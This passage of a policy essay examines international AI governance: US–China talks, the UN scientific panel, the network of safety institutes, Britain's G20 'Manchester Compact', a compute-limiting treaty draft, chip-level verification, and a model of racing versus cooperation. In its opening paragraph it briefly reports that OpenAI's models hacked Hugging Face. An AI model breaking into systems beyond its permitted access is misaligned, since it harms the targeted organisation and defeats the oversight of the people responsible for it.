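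Fear of accidents alone could explain the talks. Roytburg mentions that OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and in September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Two governments worried about such incidents have a reason to set up a hotline whether or not they have allies. A Chinese offer to accept specific limits in return for specific chips would be better evidence of leverage.

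### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers, first held in Geneva in July 2026.

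American hostility to UN work on AI began before Pax Silica. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the members of the UN's AI panel, while 117 states voted in favour. No other founder of Pax Silica voted against, so joining an American coalition had not turned those governments against the panel.

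The Security Council's session in September 2026 also suggests that the UN still gets attention. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chaired the panel, called for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", and Xi used very similar words in Washington the next day. Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and finally set up a global alert system. This sequence would include rivals from the start, unlike the one in his 2024 essay.

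The dispute between the coalitions reached the Council when Pakistan, a founder of WAICO, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as a criticism of American chip controls. If more WAICO members make the same argument, the UN may become another place where the two sides repeat fixed positions.

Neither new UN body can make binding rules. The Geneva weapons talks show that a universal forum can also stall when powerful members object, even if no coalition contributes to the deadlock.

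### The network of AI safety institutes

A smaller group has worked on how to test advanced AI. Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their institutes have run joint tests, partly to find out whether different teams get the same results from the same model. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

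Testing methods suit the leverage sequence because they are easier to share with a rival than chips are. If Chinese and American laboratories tested for dangerous behaviour in the same way, each side could better understand the other's results. Some tests would still be too sensitive to share. For example, a method for checking whether a model can help design a pathogen may itself contain instructions useful for designing one.

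China is not in the network, though Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods with China gives the network's members an obvious chance to share what they have learned. Nobody has reported that American negotiators offered China the network's methods. If they did, and China adopted those methods, it would be the first clear case of a coalition's AI safety work reaching its members' main rival.

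### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to reach both rivals through the G20, where the United States, China, Russia and India are all members. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
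- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), published by Chatham House, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Its proposal is a fairly direct test of whether a coalition member can bring a rival into an agreement. Britain helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, and the G20 has adopted AI principles drawn from a Western-led group before, in 2019.

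They could agree to the first guardrail easily, because Xi had said much the same in Shenzhen eleven days earlier. Independent checks would be much harder, because Beijing objects to outside inspections and Washington objects to international limits. If the G20 drops independent checks to get everyone's signature, the Compact will be broad but shallow, as Barrett's treaty models would predict.

Britain also has no AI law to offer as a model. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces one. That reverses the leverage sequence, in which members agree on working rules first. Britain can still offer expertise. Its AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's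 help to other countries.

### Rules backed by trade and sanctions

Some researchers have proposed coalitions that do not depend on a rival's goodwill at a summit. In *Coalition-Based Digital Governance in the Era of AI*, Snower and Twomey (2026) consider global coordination infeasible and national regulation insufficient, so they recommend coalitions as a second-best solution, organised around "Control–Accountability–Protection". Members would use interoperable standards, share infrastructure for controlling data and coordinate enforcement.

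Enforcement has three layers: trade-based compliance, "soft-power monitoring" and "hard-power sanctions". Trade-based compliance could mean that a company must meet the coalition's rules to sell in its member countries. Monitoring could expose companies and governments that break their promises, and sanctions could punish those that continue after being exposed. The aim is for people to get redress even when the company that harmed them is in another country. Separate coalitions could connect by accepting each other's standards and tests.

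Trade pressure works on companies that need the market. Suppose that following the rules would cost a developer 10% of its profits. It will comply if it earns 30% of its profits inside the coalition, but leave if it earns only 3% there. Trade pressure will not affect a military laboratory that sells nothing abroad.

The main objection is that sanctions would be hard to enforce against the states that matter most. China can retaliate by withholding rare earths, and the United States by withholding chips and models. Sanctions would be safest to use against small states, but these are the least likely to build the most dangerous systems. The design is therefore more promising for protecting consumers and keeping rules stable than for restraining either great power.

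### The United States and China in one coalition

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* avoids this problem by putting both powers in charge as the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. With only two members, neither could outvote the other, so each would in effect start with a veto. That should make the arrangement less threatening to both, but either could also block an urgent change to the rules.

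The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require the coalition to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 model from January 2025 took about four times as many calculations as the treaty would allow. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

Limits on training would not stay effective without limits on research. The draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the lower threshold could produce what now takes a run at the upper one. The treaty would therefore also restrict some AI research and check compliance through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers.

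Other states also affect how long a pause could last. The draft estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that a joint pause without wider enforcement would probably last a couple of years. It predicts that the two powers would bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, imposing sanctions. The Montreal Protocol similarly combined assistance with trade penalties, but this agreement would require states to give up far more.

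Verification is the hardest part of an agreement. Each government would suspect the other of hiding chips, and inspectors would need physical access to the known chips, at least at first. Smuggling has already made it hard to know where advanced chips are. According to the draft, once AI can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Burnham said in November 2026 that this point may be close, so a treaty signed now might need these more intrusive controls.

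The draft concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could be one such measure if they use it.

Another proposal would let rival blocs check each other's hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes AI chips with an extra security processor that can prove how the chip has been used or enforce agreed rules. Two blocs that distrust each other could each make one processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs did not match. Countries in neither bloc could also trust the device, unless the two blocs colluded. Both blocs would still have to trust the casing that protects the processors. Nesting one bloc's casing inside the other's might make this possible.

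### When the leading state would sign

Better verification is not enough to secure agreement if the leading state prefers to race. The same paper models the choice between racing and cooperating for two states. Cooperation is worth 1 to each, winning a race is worth *W*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and a state wins with probability *v* when there is no catastrophe, the expected value of racing is *W* × (1 − *p*) × *v*. The state should cooperate if this is less than 1.

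In the paper's example, where winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state already in the treaty stays as long as breaking it first would give it less than a 74% chance of winning. Quick detection helps the treaty hold because the other side can respond before the cheating state builds a lead.

The decision to enter works the same way, except that one state may start ahead. The table applies the formula to leads of several sizes and shows what a state expects to get from racing, compared with the 1 it would get from the treaty.

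| Leader's chance of winning | Leader, 10% risk of catastrophe | Other state, 10% risk | Leader, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 0.14 | 1.08 |

The paper suggests that even a leader with an 80% chance might join under plausible assumptions. But at the values in the paper's own example, that leader would stay out. The leader would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%.

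Gaining leverage can remove a state's reason to bargain. Suppose a coalition's chip controls raise the leader's chance of winning from 70% to 80%. The other state now has more reason to accept a treaty, because racing is worth only 0.27 to it. But the leader, in a stronger bargaining position, no longer wants the treaty on equal terms.

The other state could still win the leader's agreement by offering concessions. At 80%, the leader needs a treaty worth just over 1.08, while the other state gains 0.73 from an equal one, so the other state could satisfy the leader and still benefit if concessions can transfer that value. But the leader may doubt that it would receive the concessions, because they may come after it has stopped racing and given up its lead.

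The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction. Most governments would prefer defeat to extinction, which makes racing more attractive than the table suggests. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, a leader with a 70% chance would expect about 1.03 from racing and would stay out too.
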